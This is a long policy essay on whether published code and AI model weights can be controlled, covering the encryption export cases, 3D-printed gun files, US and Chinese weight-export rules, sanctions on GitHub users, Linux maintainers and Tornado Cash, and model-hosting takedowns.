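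The government replied that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. Fletcher rejected the idea that "even one drop" of this functionality should strip code of its protection as speech. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, argued that exporting encryption code was closer to supplying a tool than to speaking, because most people who want the code can't read it and only want to encrypt their messages. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

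Fletcher's ruling was also narrower than people often suggest. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code. A direct and immediate danger to the country might have justified even a prior restraint, but the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle posed one. A licensing system with firm deadlines, clear criteria and court review might also have survived.

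The ruling, Bernstein's best-known victory, lasted less than five months and never became binding precedent. On 30 September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reports that a government lawyer told the judge in October 2002 that the government would not use them to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research. The judge dismissed the case in 2003, saying that Bernstein could return if he faced a serious threat of enforcement.

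In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit ruled for Junger, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that national security can outweigh that protection. To justify a restriction, the government would have to prove that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it directly and materially. The record did not settle whether the government could prove this. Because the export rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether either version of them was constitutional.

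The government did better in a third case. Philip Karn wanted to export a diskette of encryption code, and in March 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all his arguments. An appeals court later sent the case back without overturning the decision, because responsibility for encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department.

The courts in Bernstein's and Junger's cases did not decide whether the government may control object code, or how dangerous a program must be before the government may forbid its publication, and the Supreme Court heard neither case.

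### The rules since 2000

The Commerce Department published its main relaxation of encryption export controls in January 2000. In the Federal Register (2000), it cited the "open source" approach to software development as one reason. Anyone could now post encryption source code without a licence if they charged no royalty on products made with it and sent the government a copy or the web address by the time of posting. They still could not knowingly send it to a few embargoed countries.

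Under the new rules, the government could no longer prevent publication, so it aimed only to find out what people were publishing. In 2002, its lawyers defended the notice requirement as a way to learn what encryption US intelligence might encounter.

At first, the 2000 rule was only an exception to the licence requirement, and public encryption code was still subject to the regulations. That code is now outside the regulations if it meets the conditions in *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The developer may also charge royalties.

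The notice requirement has also narrowed. Under the older rule, described in BIS's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, developers had to email the government about any public encryption source code. Since March 2021, they have had to do so only for "non-standard cryptography". The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that code that implements standard, publicly available methods needs no notice, which covers most open-source projects. A researcher who, like Bernstein, had invented a new method might still have to send the email, but would not have to wait for an answer.

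The general exemption is in *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Software counts as published when its owner makes it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The owner can do this by posting it on a website open to everyone, placing it in a public library, or handing it out at an open conference. The section has separate rules for encryption and for files used to make guns.

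### A public post and a private email

Suppose a developer in Ohio writes a program that uses a standard encryption method and posts the source code on a public site, where anyone may copy and share it. An engineer at Huawei later downloads it.

Encryption source code is normally on the US control list, and exporting it anywhere except Canada requires a licence or an exception. But this code is not subject to the regulations, because the developer has published it and it uses a standard method, for which section 742.15(b) requires no notice. Huawei's place on the Entity List doesn't change this, because the list restricts only items that are subject to the regulations. The compiled program is also exempt if the developer posts it, because its source code is public.

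If the method were non-standard, the developer would have to email the code's web address to BIS and a second government office. They would have to email them again if they moved the code to another site, but not if they updated it at the same address.

If the developer instead emails the code to the Huawei engineer without publishing it, the code remains under the regulations, and sending it requires a licence. BIS allows exports of unpublished encryption source code to many private companies abroad under an exception, but exceptions generally don't cover companies on the Entity List. Choosing a less sensitive program would not solve the problem, because American items that are not on the control list are still subject to restrictions on who may receive them (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

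A developer can therefore lawfully give Huawei a file by publishing it to the whole world, but not by sending it to Huawei alone. This distinction makes more sense as a way to protect open research and publishing while controlling private dealings than as a way to keep the code from Huawei. Unpublished help with installing or adapting the code could still need a licence, as an unpublished chip design would. Treasury sanctions, such as those that affected the developers of the cryptocurrency program Tornado Cash, are a separate matter.

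In 1997 Junger, also in Ohio, would have needed a licence for the public post.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, designed a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator, which had no serial number and which anyone with a 3D printer could make. The company posted the design files in May 2013. The State Department soon told it to take them down, treating the posting as a possible arms export, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times.

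Defense Distributed sued and lost the first appeal. The judges refused to suspend the controls while the case continued, largely because of the risk to national security, and did not decide whether the files were speech. Popular Science's headline, *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*, overstated the decision.

The federal government agreed in a 2018 settlement to allow publication of files for making guns, but a January 2020 rule restored a narrower control. Under section 734.7(c), a file for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, stays under the export regulations even after someone posts it online, if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Design files that still need converting may fall outside the rule.

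New Jersey went further. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue the company if it kept publishing files for New Jersey residents to use. That November the state made it a crime to distribute code for printing guns or gun parts to anyone in New Jersey who was not a licensed or registered manufacturer. It also banned unlicensed people from printing guns.

In response to these measures, the company took the files off its website in July and spent the next few months mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. When it resumed online publication in 2020, it screened visitors and refused downloads to people outside the United States and to New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence.

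Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is speech. The Third Circuit rejected that argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. The judges held that code can qualify for First Amendment protection, but that purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use doesn't. Someone challenging a restriction must show that it burdens an expressive use of the code. Defense Distributed had not explained in enough detail what its various files were or how people used them to express anything. It had also turned down a chance to add those details, so the court upheld the dismissal of its case.

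The judges reread the encryption cases. They thought Bernstein won because he had evidence that cryptographers used source code to communicate. They thought the court in Junger's case had been too generous, because it had protected all source code just because someone might use it expressively. They also discussed a 2001 case about a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. That court presumed the program was speech but still upheld a law against distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the program made a computer do.

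Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear the case. The main question is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the court asked it to, which requires only one justice's interest. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). By early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

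The controls did not recover the copies of the gun files that people downloaded in 2013, and those people could pass them on. But New Jersey can prosecute a company that supplies the files to its residents, as well as residents who print the guns. That probably stops some people who would have used an easy and lawful download, but not a determined person who knows where else to look.

### Why Washington relaxed the encryption controls

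The courts did not establish that code can't be controlled, though people who oppose controls on software often say the encryption fight proved it. The ruling in Bernstein's appeal was withdrawn, the ruling in Junger's appeal left the rules in place, and the government won Karn's case in the district court. BIS has never abandoned its legal argument. It still states at the start of section 742.15 that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any ideas it may convey.

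McCullagh wrote that Bernstein's case and two similar ones were credited with forcing the government to scale back its controls. The timing supports this for source code, since the Commerce Department relaxed the rules while Bernstein's rehearing was pending. His lawyers complained that officials kept changing the rules to derail the case. If they were right, the government gave up control over publication partly to avoid a ruling that might have restricted it more.

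The lawsuits had much less to do with the change in rules for commercial products, which were not at issue in Bernstein's or Junger's case. American companies that wanted to sell secure browsers and other software abroad complained that the controls gave the business to foreign competitors. Many had been shipping weakened versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all. In January 2000, in line with an agreement among exporting countries, the Commerce Department released mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from its encryption controls after a review. A 64-bit key has nearly 17 million times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

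The government continued to relax the rules on commercial exports after the courts had sent both cases back. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, dropped a 30-day waiting period for exports to some countries. In June 2002 it extended the mass-market rule to keys longer than 64 bits, again after a review. Trade explains these changes much better than free speech does.

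Encryption was also technically hard to control because the code was short enough to print, and volunteers abroad could scan it and compile a working program. They did this with PGP, an email encryption program by Phil Zimmermann. Once they had the program, the US government could not use export rules to take it back. Foreign programmers could also write their own versions, since the methods were in textbooks.

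PGP had been spreading abroad since 1991, but the government kept its export controls on encryption for almost nine more years. It investigated Zimmermann, although it never charged him. Junger said that he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules, and American companies sold weaker products abroad. The controls failed to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, but they affected Americans who obeyed the law and products that ordinary people used. That failure did not force officials to give way to the companies and the courts, but it probably made it easier for them to do so.

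The exemption for published code is only a regulation, so the Commerce Department can narrow it for particular kinds of files, as it did in 2020 for files for making guns. Anyone who publishes the affected files could challenge such a change under the First Amendment. Whether the department could narrow the exemption for model weights depends partly on whether courts would treat weights as speech.

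## American and Chinese export rules for model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of AI models under export control for the first time, but kept the exemption for anything already published. The control was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that mainly concerned chips. It created an entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. An American developer needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

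The threshold applied to the computation used in training, which can vary greatly between models of the same size. A common way to estimate it is to multiply six by the number of parameters used for each token, or short piece of text, and by the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, but uses 100 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. A model of record size could therefore have fallen outside 4E091.

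The control did not cover published weights, however much computing went into training them. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also excluded from the control any closed model weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could download the better open model instead.

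By 2026, that second exclusion could have limited 4E091 to four models at most. On the index that Mozilla cites for 1 September, four closed models ranked above the best open one, though the rule did not prescribe that index. If the Bureau had counted foreign models, each new Chinese release could have removed some American company's weights from American control.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the whole framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It said the rule would burden American companies and offend friendly countries given second-tier status. The objections were mostly about chips, and officials did not argue that weights were harmless. The department told its staff not to enforce the rule, so 4E091 was never tested in practice.

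### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In the next American control, the Commerce Department named two models instead of setting a threshold. On 12 June 2026 it required a licence for foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two of the American developer Anthropic's most capable models. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) describes the order as blocking foreigners from using them. The department acted because of the models' hacking capabilities, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank.

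Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, most likely because it could not tell quickly enough who was a foreigner. American export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If the department applied the same principle here, an Indian engineer working in Seattle would have needed a licence too, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or residence status of its users and staff.

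The department had removed the controls by 9 July, according to FDD. The controls ended too quickly to settle whether the department could lawfully treat hosted access as an export. The regulations define an export as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable 5 user receives answers, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. In 2009 the Bureau advised that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not an export, because the customer received no software or technology from the supplier.

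The government's best reply is that when a model writes a working attack program for a foreign customer, the customer receives software that an American engineer might have needed a licence to email. But this argument applies only to certain answers, and the June order covered every use of the two models, including harmless ones such as asking for a recipe.

The order restricted hosted access, which is easier to supervise than downloadable weights because the developer keeps more control. Nobody outside Anthropic could download Mythos 5 or remove its safeguards. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which RANE rated almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, was available for anyone to download.

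### China's draft catalogue

Chinese officials began closed-door talks about controls of their own in June, according to *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, an article in the technology newsletter Gradient Flow. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the companies involved included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

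Observers had been predicting Chinese restrictions since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, but the open releases continued, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies Chinese policy, describes the Chinese government's support for open weights as a hedge against American export bans on computing hardware.

The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026 would restrict open releases much less than the strictest of those options. In the commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS still saw a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones,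 as CGTN (2025) explained when the ministries last revised the catalogue.

The draft prohibits the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law, and restricts the export of models trained on "important data", the class below it. These rules apply to models of any size. According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the core technology of any other large model is restricted if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, its training took at least 10^26 operations, or its capabilities rank in the world's top ten. The training threshold is the same as in 4E091. The parameter threshold would cover the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, which 4E091 would not have covered.

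荣 applies the tests to existing models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Weights that are already public are exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it doesn't get this exemption.

A ranking is an awkward legal test because a model can drop out of the top ten a month after its developer applies for a licence, and developers may dispute which benchmark counts. The commerce ministry's answer is to keep revising the catalogue. It promises to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced, according to the full text of its answers to journalists in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). This resembles the American exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open one, except that Chinese officials would decide when a technology had fallen behind.

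Beijing took the opposite position on hosted access from Washington's June order. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that its test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Foreigners may therefore use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, but the developer can get an automatic licence in lower-risk cases, such as when it uses its own cloud service there.

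### Whether a first release needs a licence

The draft's exemption covers technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A developer publishing weights for the first time can't rely on it, because the weights aren't public until then. The ministry therefore counts open-sourcing as an export. It promises automatic licences, approved more or less as soon as the developer files, as 谢 and 黄 report. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 财新网, also distinguishes past releases, which are outside the rules, from future ones, which can get automatic licences.

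Under the draft, a first release of weights above any of the thresholds needs a licence, but the ministry intends to grant it automatically. Smaller and weaker models don't need one unless they fall under another entry, such as the one for important data.

A second duty took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology. The announcement, printed in full in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), applies this duty to selling technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of its owner to foreigners. These categories do not mention open-sourcing, but an open licence does permit people abroad to use the technology.

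The first reported cases support that reading. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that neither company had immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

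The registration form is poorly suited to open releases. It has fields for the recipient, the country and the payment, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 to anyone, anywhere, for free. Registration does give the ministry advance notice of a release, which 玉渊谭天 says is its purpose. This is similar to the notice Washington began requiring for public encryption code in 2000, when it relaxed a licensing system. Chinese officials may be using registration to prepare a licensing system.

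The founders of Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell the company to Meta that December. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. RISC-V's association lowered its members' risk by moving to Switzerland, but moving abroad may do little to protect a company from the Chinese government if its people and technology come from China.

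A model could also fall under a prohibited entry, in which case automatic licensing would not help, because nobody can get a licence for a prohibited technology. One such entry covers AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities is only restricted. The ministries seem to have specialised attack tools in mind, but most strong general models can write malicious code, so officials who read the entry broadly could use it to block an open release.

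The ministries took comments until 15 November. It is unclear whether they have since changed the draft or set an effective date. Lawyers who took part in earlier consultations told 玉渊谭天 that officials had already adjusted some AI entries as the industry developed, so the final thresholds may differ.

### One model under both countries' rules

Suppose a developer has finished a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and has not shown it to anyone. The developer used no sensitive state data to train it, and the model is not a specialised hacking tool. The table compares what the developer may do if it works in California or Beijing.

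| Step | Developer in California | Developer in Beijing, while registration applies | Developer in Beijing, under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let foreigners use the model through an API | Probably no licence, unless Commerce issues another order like June's | No registration for use alone | No licence |
| Send the weights privately to another company's servers in Singapore | Probably no licence for an ordinary company, but one for a company on the Entity List | Registration | Licence, after review |
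| Post the weights for anyone to download | No licence | Registration, judging by DeepSeek and MiniMax | Automatic licence |
| Someone abroad downloads, alters and shares the posted weights | No American licence | No registration | No Chinese licence |

The California column assumes that the Commerce Department hasn't given the developer a separate instruction. Without 4E091, no control-list entry specific to model weights is in force. As with source code, the Entity List still restricts private copies of the weights but not published ones.

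Both countries therefore treat release to the whole world more leniently than release to a few chosen recipients. A Beijing developer might need a full review to let one hospital group in Singapore run its model on the hospitals' own servers, but could get an automatic licence to give the same weights to everyone. Under the American rule, a developer that sends weights only to vetted laboratories and forbids them to share the weights further has not published them, so the weights stay under export control.

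This fits poorly with the risk-based release that Özcan and colleagues propose. Sharing a model first with a small group of outside testers would fit that approach, because a developer that learned of a serious danger could still decide not to publish. Export law makes it harder to share the model with testers first than to publish it without that step. Either government could fix this with an exemption for security testing by approved laboratories, much as the Bureau permitted security research with Huawei.

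The last row of the table matters most for forks. The ministry's test concerns technology leaving China, so it doesn't apply to an American who fine-tunes a published Chinese model in Ohio. American export rules cover the new weights unless the American publishes them.

A Chinese company that adapts a public model could still need permission to send its private version abroad, because only the original weights are public. But the company could easily avoid the parameter threshold by sending a foreign customer only an adapter, a separate file of perhaps a few billion parameters for a model the size of K3. The customer would then combine the adapter with the original weights from Hugging Face. To keep the threshold meaningful, the ministry would have to apply it to the combined model instead of the adapter.

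### The argument over controlling release

The main reason for controlling a first release is that control becomes much harder afterwards. Before release, the government has to deal with only one identifiable company. Even NVIDIA's letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control".

Frontier model weights are also easier to control than encryption code was, because programmers abroad could write their own encryption programs, but few companies can afford to train a model like K3. A government that wanted to review such models before publication would deal with few developers, most of whom it already knows.

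Opponents reply that controls would hurt the country imposing them more than they would reduce danger. According to Brookings, the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI is policies that impede American open-weight developers. Customers who want to run a model privately could still choose Chinese ones. Just Security questions whether the United States can preserve its lead by controlling access to the technology that made that lead possible, as much American policy assumes.

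This objection is much stronger against American controls than against Chinese ones, because Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open weights. If Washington barred American companies from publishing models like K3, K3 and GLM-5.2 would still be on Hugging Face. The best new open weights would be noticeably weaker if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing stronger successors, at least until developers elsewhere caught up. Beijing currently has more power than Washington over what people can download, but it proposes to grant the licences automatically.

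A purely American ban could still matter if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of any Chinese one. Because the best open models are so close behind closed ones, the ban might delay open access to the new model's abilities by a few months. Hospitals and software companies could use that time to fix the weaknesses the new model could find. The delay would help only if somebody made the repairs in time, and if neither the closed version nor its developer's research helped others reach the same abilities sooner.

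Supporters of openness also argue that publication makes models safer. 玉渊谭天 points out that testing a model costs far less than training one, so published weights allow many more researchers and governments to look for dangers. Open weights can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain an attack in July. But if outside researchers find after release that a model gives reliable help with a biological weapon, the people they are worried about will already have the weights.

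The case for some review before release is strongest for dangers that publication can't help to fix. A software company can repair a flaw that an open model discovers, and wider access may help it find the flaw first, but the human body's vulnerabilities to disease can't be patched in a comparable way. A licensing rule based on tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm would be easier to defend than one based on 2 trillion parameters, because a small model may be dangerous even when a much larger one is harmless. However, a size threshold has the advantage that a company can check it quickly.

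An automatic licence involves no such tests, but it could lead to them if the ministry later withdrew automatic treatment from a dangerous category of model. Chinese officials list preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control among their aims, along with national security and protecting important technology. They could therefore refuse a release because the model was too useful to competitors, regardless of whether it was safe.

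### Whether weights are protected speech

An American rule requiring a license to publish model weights would face a First Amendment challenge, and the earlier cases on code don't clearly favor either side. Judge Fletcher protected Bernstein's source code because cryptographers read source code to understand each other's ideas. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way, and weights more closely resemble object code, which Fletcher declined to rule on. No programmer wrote the individual weights either, so it's harder to say whose ideas they express.

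Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Open-Access AI*, argued in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute model weights. The Third Circuit's refusal to protect purely functional code in the gun-file case supports his position, because weights mostly serve to make a computer do something.

But the same decision shows a challenger what to prove. A researcher at the institute Ai2 could explain that other scientists examine the weights to see how a model represents facts or why it makes a certain mistake. Publishing them also lets colleagues check the researcher's findings. Such an explanation would be close to the evidence that persuaded Fletcher, and much more specific than Defense Distributed's claim that all code is speech. A company that releases a model only to win customers would have a weaker case.

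A challenger could also argue that blocking a model because it will explain a forbidden subject censors the explanation. Officials would have a stronger case if they based the restriction on what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network without help. That approach worked in the DVD case of 2001, even though the court accepted that the program was speech.

Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, could not normally claim First Amendment rights for its release, but Americans who wanted to download K3 might have a claim of their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require people to ask the post office to deliver foreign political mail, because the requirement burdened those who wanted to read it. A court would first have to accept that a file of weights is enough like a political magazine for that ruling to be relevant.

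Even if weights are speech, the government may restrict them if it can meet the test in Junger's case. Evidence that a model can design a dangerous virus might prove that the harm is real. But the government would also have to prove that restricting the American model reduces that harm, which would be difficult while an equally capable Chinese model was available to download.

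## Sanctions and limits on hosts, contributors and computing power

Export law exempts published code and weights, but people who store, maintain or run them still need accounts, colleagues and computers, and a government can cut off some of these. The United States often does so through sanctions, which restrict dealings with particular people, companies or places. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them. According to the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), a guide for developers, many sanctions apply even when the technology is public, and someone can break them without knowing it. They also cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties. The Treasury's list is separate from the Entity List, which includes Huawei, so Huawei's listing doesn't by itself stop American programmers from working with its engineers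 on public code.

### GitHub users in sanctioned places

In July 2019 developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea found that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had restricted their accounts. One was Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old Russian who hosted his website on GitHub. He explains in Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019) that he could lift the restriction only by proving that he didn't live in Crimea, where he had lived all his life. Tech Monitor reported that GitHub's chief executive said he regretted the decision but that the company had to obey US trade law.

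These developers mainly lost access to their private repositories, which only the owner and chosen colleagues can see. Public repositories stayed open. GitHub explained in *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) that it restricted people based on where they lived, not their nationality, and that open-source projects remained available almost everywhere.

Similar restrictions still apply in Crimea and in the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk. GitHub's current rules prevent users there from downloading or deleting the contents of a restricted private repository. Someone with a free individual account can make the repository public but can't undo that, so a developer with no other copy can recover the code only by publishing it. Many developers do have another copy, because Git, the program that GitHub is built on, normally keeps a project's full history on each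 contributor's machine.

In 2021, GitHub obtained a US licence to restore all its services in Iran, free and paid, according to its *Advancing developer freedom* (2021). It had spent two years making its case, according to Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021). The restrictions had made it harder for Iranian developers to work in private or run a business on GitHub, though developers there could still read and copy open-source code throughout. GitHub still offers no services in North Korea, and anyone the US Treasury has sanctioned by name can lose access to every feature, wherever they live.

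### Russian maintainers of the Linux kernel

A Linux kernel maintainer reviews other people's changes to one part of the code and passes the good ones up towards Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, the project's second-in-command, announced that he had removed several people from the official list of maintainers because of "various compliance requirements". heise online's *Linux* reports twelve removals. All twelve appeared to be Russian, and Torvalds endorsed the removals the following week, according to Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024).

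Serge Semin, one of the twelve, had asked for the reason and got no answer. Bottomley (2024), in *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer*, apologised to him for how the project had handled it and explained that Semin's employer was on the Treasury's sanctions list. Much of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States, so the project could not ignore American law. Bottomley hoped that this step would satisfy the Treasury and that the project would not also have to remove code it had already accepted.

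The twelve lost their authority over parts of the kernel, but they and their employers could still download it. An open-source developer told The Insider that they could also still propose changes. The Linux Foundation's guide, published three months later, suggests that their ability to do so was limited. OFAC appears to treat source code as "informational material", which most sanctions exempt, so an American maintainer should be able to accept an unsolicited bug fix from a sanctioned company's programmer. But the maintainer should not discuss with the programmer how to improve the fix, because OFAC might regard that as providing a service. Kernel developers do much of their work in such discussions. The guide also warns that accepting code to support a sanctioned company's own processor would probably be a problem, even if someone else submitted it.

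Semin had written most of the kernel's support for Baikal, a family of Russian processors. Nobody maintained that code after his removal, and developers began taking it out of the kernel in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *Russian Baikal CPUs Are Losing Their Place in the Linux Kernel*. Owners of Baikal machines can stay on Linux 6.18 or earlier, which still has the code, or keep their own fork of a newer version.

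The Baikal code was probably removed mainly because the platform would never be finished, rather than because it had lost a maintainer. Cassel (2026) gave that reason for accepting one of the removals in *Remove not-going-to-be-supported code for Baikal SoC*. Sanctions had cut Baikal off from TSMC in 2022 and left 150,000 finished processors stuck in Taiwan, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next year. Few people had a machine that needed Semin's code. Like Huawei, Baikal could keep the software but could not replace the factory that made its chips. It has since begun producing a small RISC-V chip.

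### Tornado Cash

In August 2022, the Treasury tried to sanction a program directly. The program, Tornado Cash, hides who is paying whom on Ethereum, a public ledger of payments that many independent computers maintain. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 units of Ethereum's currency, in a shared pool and receives a key to withdraw the same sum later to a different address. If hundreds of people do this at once, an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals.

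The pools are "smart contracts", programs stored on the ledger that run automatically when somebody sends them money. The developers could change the pools until 2020, when they permanently gave up that power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove the pools, or stop anyone from using them.

OFAC put Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its smart contracts on the sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used the service to launder stolen money. Americans could no longer lawfully use them, even to protect their own privacy. According to the digital-rights group EFF, GitHub took down the main copy of the source code and the main developers' accounts. EFF took up the case of Matthew Green, a computer science professor, to defend his right to publish the code.

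On 13 September the Treasury said that sanctions did not prohibit Americans from copying Tornado Cash's code, posting it online or teaching with it, according to The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*. The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode* reports that GitHub then restored the code, but people could only read and copy it. The code had been missing from GitHub, its main public host, for over a month because GitHub had gone further than the Treasury said the law required, though the pools kept running throughout.

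Six users sued the Treasury, and an appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. The law lets the President block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Judge Don Willett (2024) held that the unchangeable contracts were not the property of any foreign person or organisation. He reasoned that nobody could own them because nobody could exclude anyone else from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). Willett added that Congress could update the law to cover such software.

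The ruling was about code that nobody controlled. Tornado Cash also had contracts that people could still change, and according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, developers who keep the power to upgrade a contract may leave it open to sanctions. But the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) told the trial court that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list entirely on 21 March.

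The delisting did not end the prosecutions of the developers who founded the project, or the sanctions on one of them (Paul Hastings, *A Whirlwind of Change*). A Dutch court had already sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

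If the Treasury tried to sanction Kimi K3 itself, and not just Moonshot, an American user might cite Willett's opinion. Moonshot can't recall the published weights any more than Tornado Cash's developers could recall the pools. But Moonshot claims rights over K3 by licensing it, and if copyright protects the weights, the Treasury could argue that every copy involves a Chinese company's property. Henderson and Lemley think American copyright law probably doesn't protect them. That would make K3's licence harder to enforce, but it would also make K3 more like the pools, which could protect Americans who use the model.

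### What a model-hosting site can remove

Hugging Face can delete a model's page, suspend the account that uploaded the model, or require people to request access before downloading it. ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba runs, has the same technical control over the models on its servers. Neither can delete a file from the other's servers or from a user's disk.

Hugging Face used this power in June 2022 against GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive internet forum. The company blocked downloads within days, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies kept circulating elsewhere.

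In April 2024 a Microsoft team withdrew its model WizardLM-2 soon after publishing it, because the researchers had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already copied the weights and soon reposted them, in some cases on Hugging Face. This was lawful because Microsoft had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Removal still has some effect. Downloads are concentrated in a tiny share of Hugging Face's repositories, so deleting a popular model early could prevent many casual downloads. Programs that fetch the model automatically also stop working until someone gives them a new address. To keep a model off its site, a host would have to recognise new uploads of it. Exact copies are easy to find because identical files produce the same digital fingerprint. A compressed or fine-tuned copy has a different fingerprint, so the host would have to compare its weights with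 the original's, as researchers do to trace which models another model was derived from.

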